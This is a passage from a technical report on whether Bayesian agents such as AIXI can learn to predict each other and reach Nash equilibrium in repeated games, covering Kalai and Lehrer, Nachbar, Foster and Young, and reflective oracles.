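The running time is that of Hutter's algorithm, so a quicker program might still make the same moves as AIXItl in a particular match. But we can't expect such a program in general, and the underlying problem applies to AIXI with or without computational limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises the whole approach for defining rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. Two players cannot both meet this condition, because each would have to be much bigger than the other.

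### Only the path actually played matters for prediction

That B lies outside A's class means that the proof of convergence no longer applies. A may still learn to predict B. Dominance holds for any sequence x, whatever produced it, and taking logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w_ν)

for every hypothesis ν in the class. The left side is the mixture's total loss when one charges it −ln p for giving probability p to what happened. The mixture therefore never loses more than ln(1/w_ν) beyond what ν loses. As *Embedded Agency* puts the point, AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, and the world itself need not be computable. A needs only one hypothesis that agrees with B along the path of play that actually occurs. What B would have done on other paths does not enter into the bound.

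This condition is easy to satisfy in a chess-like game. Suppose two AIXIs, A and B, play 5,000 varied games, then settle on one drawn game and repeat it forever. B's policy is still incomputable, but the sequence of moves actually played is computable, because a program can list the first 5,000 games and then repeat the drawn one.

That program would be very long, and A does not have to wait for it. A's class also contains a hypothesis that copies ξ's forecasts for 5,000 games and predicts the repeated game from then on. This hypothesis does exactly as well as ξ during those 5,000 games, so it loses no weight. If it takes 350 bits to describe, A's forecast errors after that point add up to at most 350 ln 2, or about 243 moves' worth, over an infinite number of games.

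Two agents can predict each other accurately along the path of play without playing minimax. Suppose A can begin each game by taking an immediate draw or by entering a line in which it could force a win. If early defeats have taught A to expect a loss in that line, it may take the draw in every game. Both agents then predict each other perfectly, but A earns less than the value of the game because it never tests its mistaken belief.

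The two AIXIs with dogmatic priors are a second example. Both follow computable schedules, so each learns to predict the other with finite total error, even though neither is in the other's hypothesis class. Predicting correctly does not bring their payoffs any closer to the value.

For known games, Wyeth and colleagues use the weaker requirement, absolute continuity, in their definition of a grain of truth. Any event with positive probability in the actual play must also have positive probability under a player's beliefs, but those beliefs need not give positive weight to the opponent's actual policy. Two deterministic players produce a single infinite history, so each player's mixture must give that entire history a positive probability. The probability of the first t rounds may shrink as t grows, but it must stay above some fixed positive number. For games whose rules the players do not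 know, Wyeth and colleagues use a stronger requirement, positive prior weight on the true environment, because such players also have to learn what happens after moves they have not yet made.

### Two deterministic players cannot both learn to predict matching pennies

In matching pennies, at least one player fails to meet even the weaker requirement if both know the rules and neither randomises. This report derives this below from the payoffs alone. The closest published argument is by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, players who do not randomise either fail to predict each other or fail to act optimally on their beliefs.

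Let A and B both know that they are playing matching pennies and that neither sees the other's coin before choosing. Each is uncertain only about the other's policy, and each follows a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy. They discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

A player who wins every round from now on gets 1. Suppose that both players come to predict each other, meaning the probability each gives to the other's actual next coin approaches 1.

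Late in the match, A is almost certain of B's next coin. One option for A is to take the win in this round and to toss a fair coin in every later round. The tosses win half the time against any policy, so A expects about (1 − γ) + γ/2 from this plan. A's actual policy is optimal under its beliefs and must promise at least as much. The same holds for B. Their two expectations therefore add up to at least about

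2(1 − γ) + γ = 2 − γ,

which is more than 1.

But if the players predict each other, their expected payoffs must also be close to their actual payoffs. The probability that A gives to B's next k coins is the product of k single forecasts. Each forecast approaches 1, so for any fixed k the product does too. Rounds beyond the first k count for only γ^k of the total, which can be made as small as we like by choosing a large k. The same holds for B's forecasts of A, so each player's expected payoff approaches its actual payoff. Since exactly one player wins each round, the actual payoffs add up to 1. The sum of the expected payoffs cannot approach 1 while staying near or above 2 − γ, so the players cannot both come to predict each other.

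With γ = 0.9, each player would expect a payoff of at least 0.55, so their expectations would total at least 1.10, but the two payoffs add up to only 1. This gap also rules out long runs of near-perfect prediction. If each player gave the other's actual coin a probability of at least 99.95% for 30 rounds in a row, each would give the whole run a probability of at least 98.5%, and the later rounds would count for only about 4% of the payoff. The two expectations could then total at most about 1.07, which is less than the required 1.10. For more patient players, the gap, 1 − γ, is narrower, so the run of predictions must be longer and more accurate to produce a contradiction.

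The assumption that the players know the rules is essential, because without it the two AIXIs with dogmatic priors do predict each other. Determinism also matters, because players who toss fair coins can both correctly forecast a probability of one half.

For players of this kind, no choice of hypothesis class can restore the missing assumption, because under any class at least one player's mixture gives probability zero to the infinite history the two produce. The economist John Nachbar proved a broader theorem about the same tension between learning to predict and playing well.

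None of this determines the payoffs. Nobody can predict a minimax player's coins, so two agents that fail to predict each other may be playing well. Or only one agent may fail to predict the other, as when D predicts every coin of a short-sighted A and wins every round. With γ = 0.9, if A alone came to predict B, A's payoff from then on would be at least about 0.55 and B's at most about 0.45, although B would still expect at least 0.5.

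## When Bayesian players must reach equilibrium, and the theorems against it

If each player's beliefs leave room for what the others actually do, Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved this for players who repeat the same game forever. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each player knows its own payoffs. It need not know anyone else's.
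- After every round, each player sees what all the others did.
- Each player discounts future payoffs.
- Each player treats the other players' policies as independent of one another. With only two players, this holds automatically.
- Each player follows a best response to its beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs satisfy absolute continuity, so they rule out nothing that can happen in the actual play.

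Then, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "Within ε" means that the probabilities the two distributions give to future histories differ by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, except on histories with a total probability below ε.

The last assumption is the difficult one because it concerns the policies the players choose, which depend on their beliefs. Even with broad beliefs, one must work out the best responses and then check that the beliefs allow for them before applying the theorem.

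### Beliefs merge with the actual play

The first half of the proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let P be the true distribution over infinite histories and Q the distribution that A expects. Let L_t be the probability of the first t rounds under P divided by their probability under Q. Under Q, this ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that never falls below zero converges. Absolute continuity ensures that, with probability 1, the limit in actual play is finite and positive.

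For any stretch of play from round t to a later round s, the probability under P divided by the probability under Q is L_s/L_t. Once L has nearly converged, this ratio stays close to 1 except with small probability, however large s is. A therefore forecasts very long stretches of play almost correctly. If B always shows heads and A always expects a fair coin, absolute continuity fails, and L_t = 2^t grows without bound.

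Suppose both players are deterministic and A's beliefs give the infinite history that actually occurs a probability of 0.0100. If they give its first 500 rounds a probability of 0.0101, then after round 500 A is 99% sure of how the rest of the match will go. A player who cares about the future needs more than accurate forecasts of the next move, because small errors in those forecasts can add up over many rounds.

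### From correct forecasts to an equilibrium

Merging corrects A's beliefs only about what happens in the actual play. A may stay wrong forever about how B would react to a move that A never makes, so the players' own policies need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the second half of the proof, Kalai and Lehrer show that the play still looks like that of an equilibrium.

Suppose for simplicity that the forecasts along the path of play are exactly right. Replace A's policy with a policy Â that behaves like A until B makes a move that B's policy never makes. From then on, Â does what B had expected A to do after such a move. Define B̂ in the same way, with the roles swapped. Neither player makes such a move, so Â and B̂ produce the same play as A and B. If Â departed from its policy, B̂ would react as A had expected, and A had already judged the departure not worthwhile. The same holds for B̂,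 so the new policies form a Nash equilibrium.

This construction shows what several of the assumptions are for. B̂ must see a departure to react to it. A must know its own payoffs. Otherwise it might avoid a good move because it misjudged the reward, and no reaction by B could justify that choice. With three or more players, the others must carry out the expected reaction separately, which they can do only if the departing player expected them to act independently. Discounting limits the effect of the remaining errors, so forecasts that are slightly wrong for a long time, and possibly very wrong after that, change the expected payoff only a little.

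### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with the small class of grim trigger policies for the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Suppose each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Let g_t be the grim trigger that first defects after t rounds of mutual cooperation, and g_∞ the one that never defects first. Each player believes that the other follows one of these policies.

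Every best response to such beliefs is again a grim trigger, whatever the prior. After a defection, the other player will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before any defection, the only possible history is mutual cooperation, so a player can only choose when to defect first, if ever. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round, instead of defecting now, lowers the player's payoff by 1 in this round whatever the opponent does. It raises the next round's payoff from 1 to 4 if the opponent is still cooperating. So waiting a round is better if 0.9 × 3 × s is above 1, where s is the probability that the opponent cooperates in both rounds. This requires s to be above 0.37.

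Suppose each player gives g_∞ a weight of 10%, and otherwise expects the opponent to start defecting with a 20% chance in each round. Then s is 0.676 in the first round and rises from there, so both cooperate forever. After 20 rounds each is 91% confident that the other will never defect first, and after 40 rounds 99.9% confident. If they gave g_∞ no weight at all, both would still cooperate forever, but each would keep forecasting a 20% chance of defection in every round. Each would then assign probability 0.8^t to the first t rounds of actual play, which goes to zero as t grows, so absolute continuity would fail.

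The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but which one depends on the priors. If each player is instead 95% sure that the other will first defect in round 100, and spreads the remaining 5% over the other policies, both defect from round 99 onward.

Suppose the class also contains tit-for-tat, and A thinks that B follows g_99 with probability 85% and tit-for-tat with probability 15%. A's best plan is to cooperate through round 99 and defect in round 100. If B also defects in round 100, B is a grim trigger and A keeps defecting. If B cooperates, B is playing tit-for-tat and will copy A's defection in round 101. A then cooperates in round 101 for a reward of 0, and both cooperate from round 102 on. Counted from round 99, this plan has an expected discounted reward of about 14.5, while the best policy in the enlarged class gets about 13.9. The plan is outside the class because it defects first,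 which tit-for-tat never does, and can cooperate again after a defection, which grim triggers never do.

### Nachbar's theorems

The grim-trigger class excludes almost every way of playing the game. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) asked whether a class could contain its own best responses if nobody had tailored it to an equilibrium. He calls a class neutral if it meets five conditions. It doesn't depend on the payoffs. It treats all players alike and doesn't depend on how the actions are named. It contains the trivial variants of each of its policies, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. It doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions. For every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that uses only moves the randomising policy sometimes makes. The policies that remember only the last ten rounds form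 a neutral class, as do those that a finite program can carry out.

Ideally, each player would learn to predict the play whenever both follow policies from the class, and each would have a best response in the class. Nachbar proved that no beliefs meet both requirements if the class is neutral, neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any other), and the players are impatient enough. In many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the result holds however patient the players are.

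The proof for matching pennies is by contradiction. Suppose that a deterministic policy s in the class is a best response to A's beliefs. Let s′ be the policy for B that always shows the side s does not show, and so wins every round against s. Since s′ is a trivial variant of s, a neutral class contains it, so by the first requirement A would learn to predict the play if B followed s′. A would then expect to keep losing with s, although tossing a coin would win half the rounds on average, which contradicts the assumption that s is a best response.

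Randomising does not let A avoid this result. If a randomising policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy that uses only moves the randomising policy sometimes makes, and a neutral class contains at least one of these deterministic policies.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) generalised the result and restated it as a conflict between three properties: learnability (the first requirement above), consistency (the second), and a condition on the diversity of the class, which replaces neutrality. If a class is learnable and diverse enough, neither player's beliefs contain any of the other's best responses. The proof pairs each policy s with an "evil twin", which is a policy of the opponent. A player who learned to predict the twin would find s unprofitable. The paper also showed that players cannot avoid the problem by both randomising and settling for nearly optimal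 play, a possibility the earlier paper had left open.

His simplest example is a player A who believes that the opponent B shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. If A's prior over this probability is uniform and B has shown six heads and four tails, A forecasts heads with probability 7/12 and shows heads for certain. Once B has shown more tails than heads, A shows tails for certain. If B reasons in the same way, each player is wrongly sure that the other has a fixed bias, and in effect believes itself to be the more sophisticated of the two.

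A richer class does not remove the problem, because the best response becomes more complicated too. If the class contains every policy that a randomized program can carry out, a player who gives each one positive weight learns to predict them all. By Nachbar's theorem, no such program is then a best response. This supports Hutter's 2009 suspicion that Bayes-optimal agents usually fall outside the class on which they are built.

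In the version that Wyeth and colleagues discuss, the theorem covers only games in which the best payoff a player can guarantee with a deterministic action is strictly below the player's minimax payoff. Matching pennies qualifies because these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. A chess-like game does not, because minimax play there needs no randomness and the two payoffs are equal. The prisoner's dilemma is also excluded, because defecting is the dominant action in each round, which is one reason the grim-trigger example does not contradict the theorem.

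### Which premise to give up

For games such as matching pennies, a positive result has to give up learnability, consistency or diversity. Convergence to equilibrium requires consistency and some form of mutual prediction between the players, so Wyeth and colleagues give up part of diversity. Their class contains all computable policies and is closed under computable changes, including renaming actions. It fails only the determinism condition. In their version, this condition requires that for every randomising policy, the class contain a deterministic policy whose moves always have more than some fixed probability under the randomising policy.

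The exception comes from programs that consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of other programs and may answer at random. Let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all such programs, and let π be the policy that, in round t, asks the oracle which side of the coin T_t is more likely to show and shows the other. If T_t is deterministic, π never makes the same move as T_t in round t, so no deterministic program in the list uses only moves that π sometimes makes. The class can therefore contain a randomising best response without containing any of its deterministic versions, in which case there is no s from which Nachbar's proof can build an evil twin.

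Learnability is also a stronger condition than convergence requires. A must be able to predict every policy in B's class, whichever policy from its own class A follows, while Kalai and Lehrer's proof requires only that the players predict what actually happens. Norman (2022) replaces learnability with the weaker condition that players can learn optimal play, and shows that this is compatible with consistency in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies. He gives coordination games, in which both players do best by making matching choices, as an important class where rational players can learn an equilibrium.

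In a coordination game, two deterministic players can settle on the same action and predict each other perfectly. In matching pennies, deterministic players who know the rules cannot predict each other perfectly, because each would then expect to win more often than the payoffs allow. This argument concerns only the play that occurs, so it still applies if we require less of the players in situations that never arise. A positive result for matching pennies therefore needs players who randomise.

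### Foster and Young's theorem

Perfectly rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that such ties almost never occur if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks instead of money. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each snack.

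Suppose A gets 1 + a if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and 0 otherwise, where only A knows the small number a. Suppose also that A looks only one round ahead. If A forecasts that B will show heads with probability p, A is indifferent only if

p(1 + a) = 1 − p.

For p = 0.4975, this requires a to be about 0.01005. The value of a is drawn once, before the match, from a continuous distribution, so the probability that it exactly equals the required number is zero. A's forecasts depend only on the moves so far, and there are countably many finite histories, so the probability that A is ever indifferent is also zero. The economist James Jordan had used this argument in 1993.

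Players who are never indifferent never randomise. If A predicts with high probability that B will show heads, A shows heads. If B correctly predicts this, B shows tails, so A's prediction is wrong. So in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead. They take a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to all actions, and add to each payoff an independent random number from a continuous distribution on a small interval. Both players know the distribution, but each learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and can have any discount factors below 1. They can forecast each other's play with any learning rule that uses only observed actions, not private payoffs. If the interval is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never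 learns to predict the other, and play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The players fail even by lenient standards. Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the squared difference between its forecasts and the other player's actual probabilities, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero. This allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. Their standard for play coming close to equilibrium is similarly lenient. The theorem assumes nothing about priors and doesn't require the players to be Bayesian.

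The proof assumes that both players learn to predict, so at some point in the match both must be forecasting well for the next m rounds. Each can secure about the value of the game by tossing a coin, and since the two players' payoffs nearly sum to zero, neither can correctly expect much more. If one player were nearly certain to choose a particular action in some round, the other could earn more by winning that round and tossing a coin afterwards. Both players must therefore give every action positive probability throughout the m rounds, which requires them to be indifferent between their actions in every round.

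For a patient player, indifference no longer reduces to one simple equation, because today's move can affect the opponent's later behaviour. Foster and Young compare showing heads m times in a row with showing tails m times in a row, each followed by the best continuation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and m = 50, the first 50 rounds carry 99.5% of the total discounted weight. A higher payoff for heads in those rounds therefore always makes the first plan more attractive relative to the second, whatever happens later. At most one value of that payoff can make the plans equal, and that value has probability zero.

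A player who fails to predict in this sense need not lose any payoff. If A knows the distribution of B's possible payoffs, A's forecast averages over all the players B might be, and can approach the equilibrium probabilities even though the actual B is certain to show heads. Foster and Young also note that the frequencies of moves can converge to equilibrium while the players fail to predict each other. In matching pennies this happens in fictitious play, where each player forecasts with the opponent's past frequencies and responds optimally, as in Nachbar's example of a fixed unknown bias. Their theorem therefore rules out policy convergence, but not the convergence of frequencies or payoffs.

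Wyeth and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their setting because they allow only computable payoffs, which rules out perturbing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the reflective oracle can produce the ties that Foster and Young's players almost never reach. Some programs may run forever without choosing heads or tails, and the oracle divides the missing probability between the two. This can change A's mixture enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

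The two theorems are compatible because there are only countably many computable payoffs, which together have probability zero under any continuous distribution. But the positive result is delicate, since exactly rational players converge in the computable game only because their beliefs produce exact ties. If we keep those beliefs fixed and draw the payoffs at random from a small interval around those of matching pennies, then by Foster and Young's theorem convergence fails almost surely.

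### Players who are only nearly rational

Players that are only approximately rational do not need exact ties. Suppose each player shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is the expected advantage of heads over tails in the next round. Such a player shows heads half the time if d is zero and 55% of the time if d is 0.02. It never gives up more than 0.03 of expected reward in a round. In matching pennies, two such players can both show heads half the time and forecast this correctly. A small change in payoffs shifts this equilibrium but does not eliminate it. For example, if A's payoff for two heads rises to 1.01, the equilibrium probabilities of heads become about 50.05% for A and 49.8% for B.

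Economists have since constructed priors that lead players who respond in this smooth, nearly optimal way to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game. These economists also relax the learnability requirement, because relaxing optimality alone does not avoid Nachbar's theorem.

Each player in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* holds one hypothesis about the opponents' policies rather than updating a prior. The player plays a nearly best response to this hypothesis, regularly tests it against the opponents' recent moves, and adopts a new one if it fails. With suitable tests, the players' policies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time. This holds for any finite game, including matching pennies, where the approximate equilibria give both players payoffs close to the game's value.

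AIXI's arg max rules out such smooth responses, so these results do not extend to the two agents in Hutter's question.

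## How reflective oracles let a class contain its own best responders

Suppose A and B can read each other's programs before they play one round of matching pennies. A could try to predict B by running B's program, but if B's program starts by running A's, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but not players that consult the oracle themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solved this problem with an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Later papers used this oracle to build a class of policies that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents, which is the first thing Hutter asked for in Problem 5(j).

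### Queries and the two consistency conditions

A query has three parts: a program T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and consult the oracle, and its output is 0 or 1. Roughly speaking, the query asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if its answers meet two conditions for every query:

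- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0 at a threshold of 0.8. At exactly 0.7 neither condition applies, so the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call is a separate random draw, even if two programs send the same query.

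The conditions also cover programs that may never finish. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. It may give either answer at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

Let L be a liar program, which queries the oracle on whether L itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability y, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y were above 1/2, L would output 0 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, which makes y zero. If y were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, which makes y one. Both cases are contradictions,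 so y must be 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query 0 or 1 with equal probability, and L outputs each bit half the time.

If the threshold in L's query is 0.7 instead, the same reasoning gives y = 0.3, so L outputs 1 with probability 0.7, exactly at the threshold.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to answer every query consistently, including queries about programs that ask about each other in endless loops, which is harder than handling a single liar. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano consider two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The other lists the probability that each program will output 1, given the stage its computation has reached.

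Each table constrains the other. If the second table gives a program a probability above p, the first table must list 1 for the query about that program with threshold p. If the probability is below p, the entry must be 0, and if it is exactly p, the entry can be any number from 0 to 1. In the second table, the entry for a program about to toss a coin is the average of the entries for its two possible next states. For a program about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the first table's entry for that query.

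These rules determine which pairs may replace any given pair of tables. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a pair that may replace itself. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires the permitted replacements for each pair to form a convex set, which is a set that contains every average of its members. The freedom to randomise at exact ties ensures this. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1, the set could lack some of these averages, and L would have no fixed point.

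The existence of reflective oracles is closely related to the existence of Nash equilibria in finite games, which John Nash proved using Kakutani's theorem. For a finite set of n queries whose programs ask only about each other, each at most B times, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria provide the oracle's answers. For L alone, the game has three players, and y is the first player's probability of choosing 1. Choosing 0 gives the first player a payoff of 1/2, and choosing 1 gives a payoff equal to the probability that L outputs 1. This payoff can't depend directly on y, so a second player copies y, and a third plays a variant of matching pennies that forces the copy to be exact. In equilibrium, y is 1/2.

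### Finding an oracle by search

The fixed-point proof provides no method for finding an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches one in the limit. The algorithm lists all queries in a fixed order and builds finite tables. A table of level k gives a probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). There are (2^k + 1)^k such tables, which is 729 at level 3 and about 10^30 at level 10.

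The algorithm can test a table in finite time. It runs the programs in the first k queries for at most k steps, takes the oracle's answers from the table, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting outputs. It counts a run as producing no output if the run doesn't finish or calls the oracle on a later query. It also subtracts a small margin for rounding, so it never overestimates a probability. If even these low estimates require an answer that the table doesn't give, the algorithm rejects the table.

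When a table passes, the algorithm moves on to a table of the next level, which adds one query and changes each earlier entry by at most 2^(−k−1). If no such table passes, it backtracks. For example, suppose a table of level 3 assigns probability 3/4 to the oracle answering L's query with 1. Later changes to this entry total at most 1/8, so it never drops below 5/8. L would then output 0 more than half the time, which requires the oracle to answer 0. Once the test runs are long enough to reveal this, every extension fails, and the algorithm has to backtrack and change the entry.

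Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through the tables never fails. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm backtracks to each level only finitely often and eventually settles on an infinite path. The entries along this path converge to a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, although no one can tell whether the current path will fail later.

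An oracle that answers questions about programs' outputs need not be able to decide whether a program halts. Suppose we change a program so that it outputs 1 if it ever stops, then ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the program stops, the oracle must answer 1. But if it runs forever, neither condition applies, and the oracle may also answer 1.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose one could. A program could then use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer to any query, because knowing which programs halt is enough to find the limit of the search to any desired precision. The program could compute the answer to a query about itself, without making that query, and output the opposite. This computation involves no chance, so the oracle would have to predict the output correctly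 with certainty, which is impossible because the output is the opposite of the oracle's answer. Particular oracles can still contain extra information, because they may assign any outputs to programs that run forever. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own mixture

For a fixed reflective oracle, the class consists of all the policies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out. Some of these programs run forever after certain histories and so don't specify a next move. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that always finish, but the oracle makes it possible to use every program.

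For each program and history, there is a crossover probability q such that the oracle answers 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above it. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. If q is 0.45, the completed program outputs 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55. Another program can find q by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and ten queries locate it to within 1/1024. This search never runs the original program, so it can't get stuck if that program runs forever.

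Completing every program in this way turns the list of all programs into a list of policies, including every computable policy, since completion doesn't change a program that always finishes. Programs with longer outputs can produce one bit at a time, with the earlier bits as part of the input. An earlier version of the theory used oracles that answered questions about whole strings, but the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* argues that single-bit oracles suffice.

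The class also contains its own Bayes mixture. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) showed this in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* for prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can compute to any precision. To forecast B's next coin, a program draws a policy from the prior and simulates the coins this policy would have shown so far. It repeats this until the simulated coins match B's actual coins, then outputs that policy's next coin. Policies that fit the history well pass this test more often, so the output has exactly the mixture's probabilities.

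Simplicity weights such as 2^(−K) don't add up to 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. With such weights, as with Solomonoff's prior, a program may be unable to approach the forecasts steadily from one side. Leike and colleagues get around this for mixtures over environments, and Wyeth and colleagues do so for mixtures over policies. Their program Q uses the oracle to find its own completed probability for the history so far. If ζ is the completed version of Q, h the history and a the next action, then Q outputs a with probability

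Q(a | h) = Σ_π w_π π(h) π(a | h) / ζ(h).

The definition is not circular, because finding ζ(h) requires only Q's forecasts for shorter histories. A program can approximate the sum from below, since the oracle gives the denominator to any precision. Q may fail to produce an output with some probability, and the oracle then assigns this missing probability to the possible actions. Completion never lowers an action's probability, so

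ζ(ha) = ζ(h) ζ(a | h) ≥ ζ(h) Q(a | h) = Σ_π w_π π(ha) ≥ w_π π(ha)

for every policy π in the class. ζ therefore dominates the whole class, and it belongs to the class because a program with access to the oracle can carry it out.

### Choosing the best action with one query

Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the discounted rewards, between 0 and 1, that an agent expects from each action if it plays optimally afterwards. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

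(1 + V(heads) − V(tails)) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. If heads has value 0.52 and tails 0.50, E outputs 1 with probability 0.51, so the oracle answers 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on.

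E can sample its output without computing the output probability exactly. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit while computing the two values more and more precisely, and stops once it is clear whether the number lies below the required probability. Discounting makes this possible because rewards far in the future have only a small effect on the values.

Unlike AIXI, the agent never has to detect a tie. A deterministic optimal policy would need a fixed rule for ties, and Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies usually lie outside the class. The class does contain optimal policies that may randomise at ties.

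Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that the query works for a single decision. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated the result for sequences of decisions, and Leike and colleagues proved it. Since the class contains the mixture, it also contains a policy that is optimal for the mixture. If the oracle is limit-computable, this policy is too, whereas Leike and Hutter's upper bound for an exactly optimal AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

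Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It concentrated on players who don't know the game. For known games, it claimed that the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold, but it didn't construct the required class of policies. It also said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which the theorem doesn't require. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and the mixture ζ.

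It also extends the oracle to more than two symbols. If a program outputs rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle has to divide the missing 0.2 among the three. The 2016 definition allowed any answer at thresholds between the two limits, which is hard to extend to this case, so Wyeth and colleagues require a single crossover for each symbol. Players with different sets of actions need to share one oracle, because separate oracles would have to answer questions about each other. Sharing works if the oracle divides each player's missing probability only among that player's actions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such oracles exist and that limit-computable oracles exist for any finite set of symbols.

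### Where the half-and-half mix comes from

In the single round of matching pennies discussed earlier, each player knows the other's program. If B shows heads with probability b, A wins with probability b by showing heads and with probability 1 − b by showing tails. A's program E therefore outputs 1 with probability b. B wins when the coins differ, so if A shows heads with probability a, B's version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

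Suppose b is above 1/2. The oracle's answer then makes A show heads for certain, so a = 1. B's program therefore never outputs 1, so B shows tails for certain, and b = 0. If b is below 1/2, A shows tails for certain, B responds with heads, and b = 1. Both cases contradict the assumed value of b, so b = 1/2. By the same reasoning, a = 1/2. The two players together behave like the liar program, and their randomness comes from the oracle's coin tosses.

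The draws must be separate. If the oracle gave the same random answer to everyone who sent a given query, B could send A's query, learn which side A was about to show, and win every time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for one-round games in general, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets the two conditions for the players' queries. The oracle's probabilities depend on the payoffs. For example, if A values a win with two heads twice as much as a win with two tails, the oracle's answers lead B to show heads with probability 1/3, which keeps A indifferent. Leike and colleagues extend the result to computable games of any length, showing that some programs respond optimally to each other even after histories that never occur.

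In Hutter's question, however, the players don't know each other's programs. Suppose A forecasts B's coins with ζ and looks only one round ahead. A then randomises only if ζ gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Some programs in the class force ζ to give exactly that probability.

The policy D always shows the side to which A's mixture gives the lower probability, so it can't belong to the class. The nearest program in the class, D′, asks the oracle whether ζ gives heads a probability greater than 1/2 and shows the opposite of what the answer indicates. Whenever ζ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, D′ shows the less likely side, which more than doubles the ratio of the history's probability under D′ to its probability under ζ. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the expected logarithm of this ratio doesn't fall. By dominance, the ratio can never exceed 1/w, where w is the prior weight of D′.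 If w is 2^(−10), the forecast differs from 1/2 in fewer than ten rounds on average, even in an endless match.

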